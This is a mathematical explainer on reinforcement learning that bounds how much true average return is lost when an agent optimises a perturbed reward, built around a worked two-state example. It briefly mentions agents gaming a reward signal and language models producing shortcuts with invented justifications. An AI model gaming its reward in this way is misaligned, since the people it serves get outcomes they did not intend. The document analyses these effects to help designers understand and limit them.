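# How much average return is lost when an agent optimises a perturbed reward

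## What exactly is being bounded?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make a sequence of decisions. The designers express what they want as a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and training searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The reward used in training is rarely exactly the one the designers care about. They may have estimated it from data, added bonuses to speed up learning, or forgotten something. They then judge the agent by a different reward from the one it was trained on. A body of theorems bounds how much of the intended reward the agent gives up, given a bound on how much the two rewards differ.

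The designers judge the agent's final behaviour by the true reward, $r$, but the agent optimises the perturbed reward, $\hat r$.

$\hat r$ can differ from $r$ for many reasons. Designers add shaping bonuses for intermediate progress. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly rather than try to win (potential-based shaping, a special family of bonuses, is provably harmless). Reward models learned from human choices add other errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a person who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, where a common learning method would credit the vegetables themselves. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on two other sources: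 corruption of the reward signal, of which random noise is the mildest case, and rewards that depend on only some of the features that matter. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, and regularisers, such as a bonus for acting randomly, also pull the agent away from the true objective. These two fit the description of a perturbed reward less neatly, because discounting changes how the agent adds up rewards and a bonus for randomness depends on the agent's whole distribution over actions in a state.

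### The model and a two-state example

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Both sets are finite here, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that many interesting phenomena already arise in this case. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well, but averaging over the possible next states reduces such a reward to the form $r(s,a)$ without changing any expected total.

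A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the entire history, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) recalls the classical result that using the history does not improve the best achievable performance. It is therefore enough to consider stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, possibly at random. A stationary policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state.

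Take an MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which do with certainty what their names suggest. Staying in A pays 1.0 per step. Staying in B pays 0.8. Switching pays 0 in either direction. There are four deterministic policies:

| Action in A | Action in B | Average return from A | Average return from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | switch | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| switch | stay | 0.8 | 0.8 |
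| switch | switch | 0 | 0 |
| stay | stay | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The average return in the last two columns, also known as the gain, is the long-run reward per step:

$$\rho_r(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_0,a_0)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_1,a_1)]+\dots+\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})]}{T}.$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expectation when the agent follows $\pi$. One-off losses don't affect the average in the limit. An agent that starts in B and switches to A earns 0 on its first step and 1.0 on every later step, so its average over $T$ steps is $(T-1)/T$, which tends to 1.0.

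Under "stay, stay" the average return depends on where the agent starts, and under "switch, switch" the agent alternates forever, so the probability of finding it in A never converges. Many treatments rule out such cases. Belomestny and colleagues, for instance, assume that the state distribution converges quickly to a single limit under every policy. Average return can be defined without this assumption. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, use limits of running averages, which exist for every stationary policy in a finite MDP, and define the gain separately for each starting state. From here on the starting state is fixed, so each stationary policy has one average return.

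### Why average return is linear in the reward

The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the long-run share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The shares are non-negative and add up to 1. The alternating policy, for example, spends half its time on "switch in A" and half on "switch in B".

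These shares give another way to write the average return. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its reward. Average this over the first $T$ steps. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the same at every step, so it comes out of the sum over time, and what remains next to it is the average probability of being at $(s,a)$. Letting $T$ grow gives

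$$\rho_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, so for a fixed policy, average return is a linear function of the reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, and adding a constant to the reward raises every policy's return by that constant, so neither change affects the ranking of policies.

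The average return is not linear in the policy. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in each state to decide whether to stay or switch. Its action probabilities are halfway between those of the policy that goes to A and stays there (average return 1.0) and those of the policy that goes to B and stays there (0.8). The agent spends a quarter of its time on each of the four state-action pairs, so its average return is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.45. This is below the midpoint of 0.9 because half of its steps are switches, which earn nothing.

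Not every list of shares is possible. In the long run an agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it, which gives one balance equation per state:

$$\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

In the two-state example, this means that switches out of A are as frequent as switches out of B. If $x$ is the share of time spent staying in A, $y$ the share spent staying in B, and $z$ the share spent on each kind of switch, then the constraint is $x+y+2z=1$ and the average return is $x+0.8y$. The possible values of $(x,y,z)$ form a triangle whose corners correspond to staying in A for good, staying in B for good, and alternating.

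A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so for any reward in this MDP, one of those three behaviours is optimal. The same reasoning applies to shapes with more corners. Karwowski and colleagues state, for discounted returns, that the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex solid whose corners come from deterministic policies, and that finding the best policy means maximising a linear function over this solid. Perturbing the reward doesn't change the solid, but it changes the direction in which the agent maximises. As that direction turns further from the original, the agent typically stays at its old corner for a while and then jumps to another one.

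### The loss

The perturbation is the difference $\delta=\hat r-r$, one number for each state and action. By linearity,

$$\rho_{\hat r}(\pi)=\rho_r(\pi)+\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\delta(s,a),$$

so the perturbation changes the apparent return of a policy by the average of $\delta$ over the places the policy visits. An error at a state-action pair that a policy never visits has no effect on that policy's return, however large the error is.

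Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that results from training on $\hat r$. With exact optimisation it is a policy with the highest average return under $\hat r$. The loss is what it gives up under the true reward:

$$\text{loss}=\max_\pi \rho_r(\pi)-\rho_r(\hat\pi).$$

Both terms use $r$, so the agent's score on its own reward $\hat r$ does not appear, and a high score there may mean very little. If several policies tie for best under $\hat r$, the loss depends on which one training returns, so a guarantee has to cover the worst of them.

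The simplest measure of a perturbation's size is the uniform error, $\varepsilon=\max_{s,a}|\delta(s,a)|$, the largest error at any state-action pair. The perturbation shifts a policy's average return by an average of values of $\delta$, all of which lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so no policy's return shifts by more than $\varepsilon$. The loss therefore never exceeds $2\varepsilon$.

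Suppose that $\hat r$ gives 1.1 for staying in B and agrees with $r$ everywhere else. Then $\delta$ is 0.3 at one pair and zero at the other three, so $\varepsilon=0.3$. The trained agent goes to B and stays there, where it receives 1.1 per step under $\hat r$ but only 0.8 under $r$. The best it could have received under $r$ is 1.0, so the loss is 0.2. The difference between 1.1 and 0.8 is a separate quantity, which measures how much $\hat r$ overstates the agent's true reward. If $\hat r$ had instead given 0.95 for staying in B, the uniform error would have been 0.15 and the loss zero, because A would still have been better under $\hat r$.

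### Relative value and span

Average return ignores anything that happens only once. Some of the theory needs to keep track of such things, because an agent that an error keeps knocking off course pays the one-off cost of recovery again and again. The relative value function $h$, also called the bias, does the accounting. It gives how much more total reward the agent can expect from one starting state than from another, after subtracting the average return at each step. For an optimal policy, where the best average return $\rho^\star$ is the same from every starting state, $h$ satisfies

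$$h(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\rho^\star+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big\}.$$

In the example, $\rho^\star=1$. The best action in A is to stay, which earns 1.0, the same as the average, so the equation there holds for any value of $h(A)$ and we can set $h(A)=0$. The best action in B is to switch to A, which earns 0, one less than the average, so $h(B)=-1$. This means that an agent starting in B earns one unit less in total than an agent starting in A, if both act optimally. Staying in B would be worse than switching, because it gives $0.8-1+h(B)=-1.2$.

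Adding a constant to $h$ leaves the equation unchanged, so only differences between states matter. The natural summary is the span, the largest value of a function minus its smallest. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) notes that the optimal $h$ is unique only up to such a shift, but its span is unique. Here the span is 1.

The span reflects how hard it is to get back from a bad state to a good one. For rewards between 0 and 1, it never exceeds the diameter of the MDP, which is the expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. In the two-state example, the span and the diameter both equal 1. Zurek and Chen prove that, with other parameters held fixed, a number of samples proportional to the span plus one is enough to guarantee a near-optimal policy in an environment with unknown transitions.

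### Discounted and episodic returns

Much of the literature does not use average return at all. The commonest alternative is the discounted return, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each successive reward:

$$V_\gamma^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_0,a_0)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_1,a_1)]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_2,a_2)]+\dots\qquad\text{with } s_0=s.$$

Murphy interprets $\gamma$ as if the interaction ended at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The expected lifetime is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 20 for $\gamma=0.95$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. A discounted return is a total over this lifetime, and multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives an amount per step.

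The same factor, $1-\gamma$, converts the occupancy measure. Both Grand-Clément and Karwowski and colleagues define the discounted version as $\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)$. The probabilities of all the pairs sum to 1 at each step, so the entries of this measure sum to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the entries into shares that sum to 1, and the per-step discounted return is again the sum of share times reward. Linearity therefore holds for discounted returns as it does for averages. A loss of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted total is equivalent to a loss of $2\varepsilon$ per step, although the first number is much larger when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

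Multiplying the discounted return by $1-\gamma$ does not make it equal to the average return, because discounting gives early steps more weight. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the agent starts in B, switches to A and stays there. Its discounted return is $0.99/0.01=99$, or 0.99 per step, while its average return is 1.0. The missing 0.01 is the reward lost by starting in B, spread over a lifetime of 100 steps. In general, for an optimal policy and $\gamma$ close to 1, the discounted return from state $s$ is roughly $\rho^\star/(1-\gamma)+h(s)$, and Zurek and Chen use the limit of this relation to define $h$. The per-step gap is therefore about $(1-\gamma)|h(s)|$, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

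In episodic problems the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$, and its return is the plain sum of the rewards. Dividing by $H$ gives the return per step, and the occupancy measure becomes the expected share of the $H$ steps spent at each pair, so the return is again linear in the reward. The optimal action may now depend on how many steps are left, so Grand-Clément treats the same state at different steps as different states. In the example, an agent in B with ten steps left should switch, which earns 9 in total, or 0.9 per step, compared with 0.8 per step for staying. With four steps left, it should stay, because switching earns 3 in total and staying earns 3.2. Dividing by $H$ puts both results in units of reward per step, but the policy that is best over four steps has an average return of only 0.8 if the agent follows it for ever.

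## How much can a small error in the reward cost?

The loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ in every finite MDP, however large it is and however hard it is to recover from a bad state. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, suggests a larger loss. In the blog post *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Langlois asked how much worse things get when the reward is only slightly wrong. Splitting the loss into three terms gives the answer, as well as several bounds sharper than $2\varepsilon$.

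### Splitting the loss

Let $\pi^\star$ be a policy with the best average return under $r$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy. Write $\rho_\delta(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$ for the average perturbation that a policy meets, which is also the average return it would have if $\delta$ were the reward. Adding and subtracting the two policies' returns under $\hat r$ gives

$$\rho_r(\pi^\star)-\rho_r(\hat\pi)=-\rho_\delta(\pi^\star)+\big[\rho_{\hat r}(\pi^\star)-\rho_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big]+\rho_\delta(\hat\pi).$$

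The term $-\rho_\delta(\pi^\star)$ is positive when $\hat r$ undervalues the best policy on the pairs that this policy visits. The bracket is positive only when the trained policy does worse than $\pi^\star$ on $\hat r$. The term $\rho_\delta(\hat\pi)$ is positive when $\hat r$ overvalues the trained policy. This identity holds for any $\hat\pi$, however the agent obtained it.

An exact optimiser makes the bracket zero or negative, since no policy scores higher than $\hat\pi$ on $\hat r$. Dropping it leaves

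$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\rho_\delta(\hat\pi)-\rho_\delta(\pi^\star).$$

In the two-state example with the bonus of 0.3 for staying in B, the best policy stays in A and never receives the bonus, so the undervaluation term is 0. The bracket is $1.0-1.1=-0.1$. The trained policy stays in B, where the perturbation is 0.3 at every step. The three terms add up to the loss of 0.2. Without the bracket, the bound is 0.3, which exceeds the loss by the 0.1 margin by which the trained policy outperforms $\pi^\star$ on the perturbed reward. The bound is therefore looser when this margin is larger.

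The derivation does not require $\pi^\star$ to be optimal under $r$, and Langlois points out that any known policy, such as a human demonstrator's, can take its place. The inequality then limits how far the trained policy can fall below the human, and designers may find it easier to check the reward on the states that a human visits than on those that an unknown optimal policy visits. Langlois also notes that the direction of an error matters, since overestimates do no harm on the pairs that $\pi^\star$ visits and underestimates do no harm on those that $\hat\pi$ visits. This becomes important when the reward is learned from data.

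### Range, span and uniform error

The inequality above involves $\pi^\star$, which designers rarely know, and $\hat\pi$, which they don't have before training. A bound that they can state in advance has to cover every possible pair of policies:

$$\rho_\delta(\hat\pi)-\rho_\delta(\pi^\star)\;\le\;\max_\pi\rho_\delta(\pi)-\min_\pi\rho_\delta(\pi)\;\le\;\operatorname{span}(\delta)\;\le\;2\varepsilon.$$

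The range of $\delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest average perturbation that any policy can collect. It is at most the span, because an average of values of $\delta$ lies between the smallest value and the largest. The span is at most $2\varepsilon$, because every value lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

These three numbers can differ widely. If $\hat r$ adds 0.3 to every reward, then $2\varepsilon=0.6$, but the span and the loss are both zero. With the bonus for staying in B, the range and the span are both 0.3, while $2\varepsilon$ is still 0.6. If the bonus of 0.3 is instead for switching from A to B, the span is again 0.3, but the agent has to switch back before it can collect the bonus again. The range is therefore 0.15, because the agent can collect at most 0.15 per step, by alternating forever. An error in a state that the agent can visit only once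 adds nothing to the range, however large the error is.

Existing methods can compute the range by solving the MDP once with $\delta$ as the reward and once with $-\delta$, then adding the two optimal average returns. This requires the transitions and the perturbation, but not the true reward. Designers who add their own bonus to a reward they can observe but can't write down, such as user ratings, can therefore work out how much average return they might lose before they know anything about the ratings.

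Without knowledge of the true reward, no upper bound on the loss can be smaller than the range. Fix any perturbation $\delta$ and suppose the true reward is $r=-0.99\,\delta$. The perturbed reward is then $\hat r=0.01\,\delta$, so the trained agent collects as much of $\delta$ as it can, while the best policy under $r$ collects as little as possible. The loss is 0.99 times the range, and replacing 0.99 with a factor closer to 1 brings it arbitrarily close to the range. This true reward is contrived because it nearly cancels the perturbation, leaving the agent to optimise a scaled-down copy of $\delta$. Knowing more about $r$ often allows a smaller bound.

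### Is the factor of 2 necessary?

The loss can reach $2\varepsilon$ only if the error changes the returns of both policies. In the original two-state example, if $\hat r$ adds 0.101 to the reward for staying in B and subtracts 0.101 from the reward for staying in A, the perturbed rewards are 0.901 for B and 0.899 for A, so the agent goes to B. Its loss is 0.2, while $2\varepsilon$ is 0.202. With errors of exactly 0.1, the two states tie at 0.9, and if training returns the policy that stays in B, the loss equals $2\varepsilon$.

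Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions, with rewards $1$ and $1-2\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. Errors of $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions make the two actions look equal, so an agent may choose the worse one and lose $2\varepsilon$. Therefore no general bound of the form "constant times uniform error" can have a constant below 2.

The bound can still be uninformative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so $2\varepsilon$ excludes nothing once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. An error of 0.5 at a single state-action pair is enough for this. Langlois gives the example of a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere, so approximating it means deciding what to value rather than how much to value it. If the true reward is 1 at a single target and the estimate puts the 1 at a neighbouring point, the two functions look almost the same on a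 graph, but $\varepsilon=1$.

Abram Demski objected in a comment on the post that uniform bounds are often unrealistic. He expected the error to be small on average over some distribution, such as the plans humans might think up, but very large in a few cases, such as when the agent games the reward signal completely. A maximiser may well seek out those cases. The theorem still holds, but its assumption is hard to satisfy because $\varepsilon$ must bound the error on every pair the agent could reach, including pairs nobody has examined.

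Another commenter added that the argument assumes a correct model of the system and no adversarial pressure. It does need a correct model, because the terms in the decomposition cancel only if each policy's occupancy measure is the same in training as in use. But if $\varepsilon$ bounds the error everywhere, the result holds even for errors that an opponent chose to be as harmful as possible. An opponent can still find the pairs where the error exceeds the designers' estimate of $\varepsilon$.

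### Discounted and episodic totals

The bound is usually $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted setting and $2H\varepsilon$ over an episode of $H$ steps. Both follow from the same decomposition. The perturbation changes a policy's discounted return by at most $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and its $H$-step return by at most $H\varepsilon$. The factor of 2 arises because the returns of both $\pi^\star$ and $\hat\pi$ can change by this amount.

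With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted bound is 2, which is again 0.02 per step. For an episode of 100 steps, the bound is also 2 in total and 0.02 per step. The totals are larger only because they add up the loss over many steps, so they don't show that long horizons amplify errors in the reward.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, reached the discounted bound while studying how an agent can reuse what it has learned when the task changes but the environment doesn't. For instance, a factory might make the same goods while their prices change. Suppose the agent has an optimal policy for reward $r_j$ and applies it to a task with reward $r_i$. In this report's terms, $r_i$ is the true reward and $r_j$ is the perturbed one.

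Their argument uses action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. Barreto and colleagues split the loss into two differences: between the optimal action values of the two tasks, and between the action values of the transferred policy under the two rewards. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), bounds each difference with a short recursion. Let $D$ be the largest difference at any state-action pair. It has two sources: the immediate rewards, which differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the values at the next step, which differ by at most $D$ and count with weight $\gamma$. Hence $D\le\varepsilon+\gamma D$, which rearranges to $D\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Two such differences make $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.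 (Errors in the transitions cost more, because in *Robust Successor Features* (2026) the corresponding term also grows with the action values themselves.)

A less direct argument can loosen the bound by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Barreto and colleagues also prove that an agent acting on action values with errors of up to $e$ can lose up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which they note matches the classical penalty for approximation in reinforcement learning. A reward error of $\varepsilon$ produces action-value errors of up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Together, these give a loss of up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ is 200 in total, or 2 per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1 per step, while the direct argument gives a bound of 0.02 per step.

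The chained bound is so weak because it doesn't use the fact that the errors all come from the reward. Action values computed from $\hat r$ are wrong for the actual task but exactly right for $\hat r$, so their errors are consistent with one another. The penalty for approximation has to allow for arbitrary errors, including ones that overstate the value of the chosen action afresh at every step.

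### Why the policy can jump

A small error costs little even when it changes the agent's behaviour completely. The best achievable average return, as a function of the reward, is

$$\rho^\star(r)=\max_\pi\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

This maximum is always attained at one of the finitely many corners of the solid of occupancy measures, which *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes for both average and discounted returns. So $\rho^\star$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of $r$. Such a function is convex and piecewise linear, which means its graph consists of flat pieces that meet in upward-bending creases. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties for optimal discounted values when the reward is a weighted sum of several objectives and the weights vary.

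The function is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If every reward moves by at most $\varepsilon$, each policy's average return moves by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the maximum. For discounted returns the multiple is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Csáji and Monostori (2008) proved this for agents that minimise costs in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*. They were studying environments that drift over time, and concluded that slight changes in the environment change the optimal value only slightly.

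This result compares the best score under $r$ with the best score under $\hat r$, each achieved by its own optimal policy. It doesn't bound the loss, which depends on the score of $\hat\pi$ under $r$. That score can be lower than the score of $\hat\pi$ under $\hat r$ by up to another $\varepsilon$, so the bound on the loss has a factor of 2.

In the two-state example, let $x$ be the perturbed reward for staying in B, and leave the other rewards correct.

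| $x$ | Best average return under $\hat r$ | Trained agent ends up in | Loss | Span of $\delta$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.0 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | A or B | 0 or 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.10 | 1.1 | B | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1.50 | 1.5 | B | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

The best return under $\hat r$ is the larger of 1 and $x$. It is continuous in $x$, flat up to $x=1$ and rising with slope 1 after that. The slope is the share of time that the optimal policy spends staying in B, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=1$. The true return of the trained policy drops from 1.0 to 0.8 at the same point and stays at 0.8 as $x$ increases further.

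At $x=1.1$, the graph has slope 1. Extending that straight piece back to the true value, $x=0.8$, gives a height of 0.8, which is the trained policy's return under the true reward. The graph's height there is 1.0, so the loss is 0.2. In general, the return of $\hat\pi$ is a linear function of the reward that touches the graph at $\hat r$ and never rises above it, and the loss is the gap between the two at $r$. The loss is zero if the graph has no crease between $\hat r$ and $r$.

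In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studies how the set of optimal actions in a state can jump as the reward changes, for discounted returns and with large language models in mind. Starting from the Lipschitz bound on optimal action values, Xu shows that if a sequence of rewards converges and an action is optimal for all of them, it is also optimal for the limit. But an action that is optimal for the limit may not be optimal for any reward in the sequence. A slight change in the reward can therefore remove actions from the optimal set, though it can't make a clearly worse action optimal.

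Xu proves that the optimal policy depends continuously on the reward when every state has a single optimal action under the original reward and all nearby ones. With finitely many actions, the policy therefore doesn't change at all if the reward error is small enough. Suppose the best action in each state beats every other by at least $m$ in action value. A reward error of $\varepsilon$ moves each action value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the best action stays best as long as $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)<m$.

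At a tie, Xu proves that a jump is always available. Suppose two actions are equally good in some state. His proof raises the action value of one of them by a small amount $e$ and then works backwards to a reward for which the altered values are exactly optimal:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This reward differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)e$. However small $e$ is, the raised action is now the only optimal one, so an agent that had been choosing the other action has to switch.

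The two-state MDP with $\gamma=0.99$ has such a tie when the reward for staying in B is 0.99. An agent in B can stay, for a discounted total of 99, or switch to A, which gives no reward for one step and 1.0 per step from then on, also for a total of 99. To raise the value of staying by 0.1, the formula sets the reward for staying in B to 0.991 and the reward for switching from A to B to −0.099, and leaves the other two rewards unchanged. Staying is then strictly better, so an agent that had split ties evenly would go from staying half the time to always staying. Xu calculates that with $m$ tied actions, the agent moves $(m-1)/m$ of its probability, which is at least one half, no matter how small the change in reward.

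These propositions concern behaviour and do not by themselves imply any loss. Both actions were optimal before the change, so either gives the same return under the original reward. A jump from one to the other can cause a loss when the actions are equally good under the training reward but not under the true reward. Suppose $\hat r$ is 1.0 for staying in either state, but the true reward for staying in B is 0.8. The loss is then 0 if a further bonus of 0.001 is added for staying in A, and 0.2 if it is added for staying in B. The training reward was already off by 0.2 before the bonus, and the loss stays within the span of the total error.

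Xu interprets several failures of language models in the same way. A reward that checks only the final answer gives equal reward to many ways of reaching it, including a shortcut followed by an invented justification. A small extra term in the reward can then switch the model from one kind of answer to another. He adds that designers can use this deliberately. For example, a small length penalty can favour the shorter of two correct answers. The mathematics is consistent with these cases, but it can't establish that ties were the cause in any particular model, because practical training is far from exact optimisation.

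### When a small error costs nothing

In the table, the loss is zero until the error reaches a threshold. The reason is that an MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so their average returns can take only finitely many values. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best of these values and the next one down. If

$$\operatorname{span}(\delta)<\Delta,$$

the loss is zero. The proof takes two lines. A deterministic policy loses either nothing or at least $\Delta$. An exactly trained policy loses at most $\operatorname{span}(\delta)$, which is less than $\Delta$, so it loses nothing. If training returns a randomised policy, its occupancy measure is a mixture of those of deterministic policies that are all optimal under $\hat r$, and the argument applies to each of them.

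In the example, $\Delta=1.0-0.8=0.2$. If the perturbed reward for staying in B is 0.95, the error has a span of 0.15, which is less than $\Delta$, so the condition guarantees zero loss. The bound based on the uniform error would not guarantee this, because $2\varepsilon=0.3$ is greater than $\Delta$. Replacing the span with the range in the condition guarantees zero loss in even more cases.

The same reasoning gives the worst loss for every size of error. The deterministic policies in the example lose 0, 0.2 or 1.0 (the last by alternating forever), and the loss can't exceed $2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1, the loss must be 0. From 0.1 up to 0.5, it can reach a maximum of 0.2. At 0.5 it can reach 1.0, because adding 0.5 to both switches and subtracting 0.5 from both stays makes alternating look as good as staying in A. The worst loss is therefore a step function of $\varepsilon$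 that equals $2\varepsilon$ at each jump.

Csáji and Monostori quote a similar result for discounted problems from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's textbook. For any MDP, an agent acting on estimated values is exactly optimal if the error in those values is below some threshold.

In large problems, the gap $\Delta$ is rarely big enough to be useful. With 20 states and 2 actions there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, deterministic policies. If their average returns all differ and lie between 0 and 1, neighbouring values are less than a millionth apart on average. The best policy may still have a much higher return than the rest, but usually many policies differ from it only in a state that hardly affects the return, and then $\Delta$ is tiny. The agent will probably lose some return in such a problem, but no more than $2\varepsilon$.

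### Adding errors on purpose

Some theorists deliberately perturb the reward because ties complicate their proofs. They study sample complexity, the number of samples an agent needs from a simulator to find a nearly optimal policy when the transitions are unknown. A natural method is to draw the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimate the transition probabilities, and solve the estimated MDP. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also add a small random number to each reward before solving the estimated MDP.

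The noise is there to separate the best policy from its rivals. The policy that is best in the estimated MDP depends on the very samples that the proof needs to test it with. Li and colleagues untangle this dependence by comparing the estimated MDP with slightly altered versions of it, and the comparison is useful only if the alterations don't flip the optimal policy. With noise of size $\xi$, they show that in every state the best action beats all others by at least

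$$\omega=\frac{\xi\,p\,(1-\gamma)}{3\,|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|^2}$$

in discounted value, except with probability $p$. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The form of the expression makes sense: a number drawn evenly from an interval of length $\xi$ seldom lands within a much smaller distance of one particular point, and the proof has to exclude that event for every pair of actions in every state. For two states, two actions, $\gamma=0.99$, $\xi=0.01$ and $p=0.05$, the guaranteed margin is about two ten-millionths.

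Such a small margin is enough because the required number of samples depends on it only logarithmically. The return lost to the noise is proportional to the noise's size, so the noise should be extremely small. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives its size as a constant times $(1-\gamma)$ times the target accuracy, divided by $|\mathcal S|^5|\mathcal A|^5$. With 10 states and 10 actions, that denominator is ten billion. Adding the noise lets Li and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies with far fewer samples. Up to logarithmic factors, earlier theory needed at least $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ samples per state-action pair, or 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, while theirs needs $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100.

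Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, use the same device and bound its effect with the decomposition from the start of this section's argument, plus a term for the estimated transitions. They draw the noise uniformly between 0 and $\zeta$ and bound the resulting loss in total discounted return by $2\zeta/(1-\gamma)$. The span bound would halve this, because noise in that range has a span of at most $\zeta$, but they don't need the better constant. When they carry the result over to average return, their choice of parameters makes $\zeta$ equal to 1/76 of the loss they accept. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* also treats the perturbed reward as a minor complication in its proof.

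*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) solves the estimated average-return problem directly rather than through a discounted one. With $n$ samples per state-action pair, one of its theorems adds noise of at most $1/(2n^2)$ to the reward. For $n=1000$ this is 0.0000005, and by the span bound it lowers the average return by at most that much per step. The error from estimating the transitions is much larger, about 0.03, because it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. The noise also allows planning to find an exactly optimal policy for the perturbed model, with high probability, in a number of steps roughly proportional to $n$.

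For discounted returns, Zurek and Chen then show that the method achieves the best possible sample complexity without noise, so the ties had been a problem for the earlier proofs, not for the algorithm. One of their average-return guarantees, which depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades, still relies on added noise, but they conjecture that it is unnecessary there too.

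## What if the model of the environment is wrong too, or training stops short?

The $2\varepsilon$ bound assumes that the agent trains in an exact copy of the environment, that it finds the best policy for $\hat r$, and that its performance is averaged over an unlimited run. Each assumption dropped adds a term to the bound. The term for errors in the modelled transitions can be by far the largest, because it depends on how long the agent takes to recover from a mistake.

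### What the reward-only bound does not need

Theorems about average return usually assume something about how the states connect. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) lists the common assumptions. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting. In a unichain MDP, every deterministic policy has exactly one recurrent class. An ergodic MDP also rules out periodic cycling. A multichain MDP can have several recurrent classes under the same policy, so the average return may depend on where the agent starts. Another common assumption is that the MDP is communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other.

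The $2\varepsilon$ bound requires none of these assumptions, because a long-run average of errors can't exceed the largest error, wherever the agent starts and however the states connect. The two-state example is neither ergodic nor unichain, because the policy "stay, stay" has two recurrent classes.

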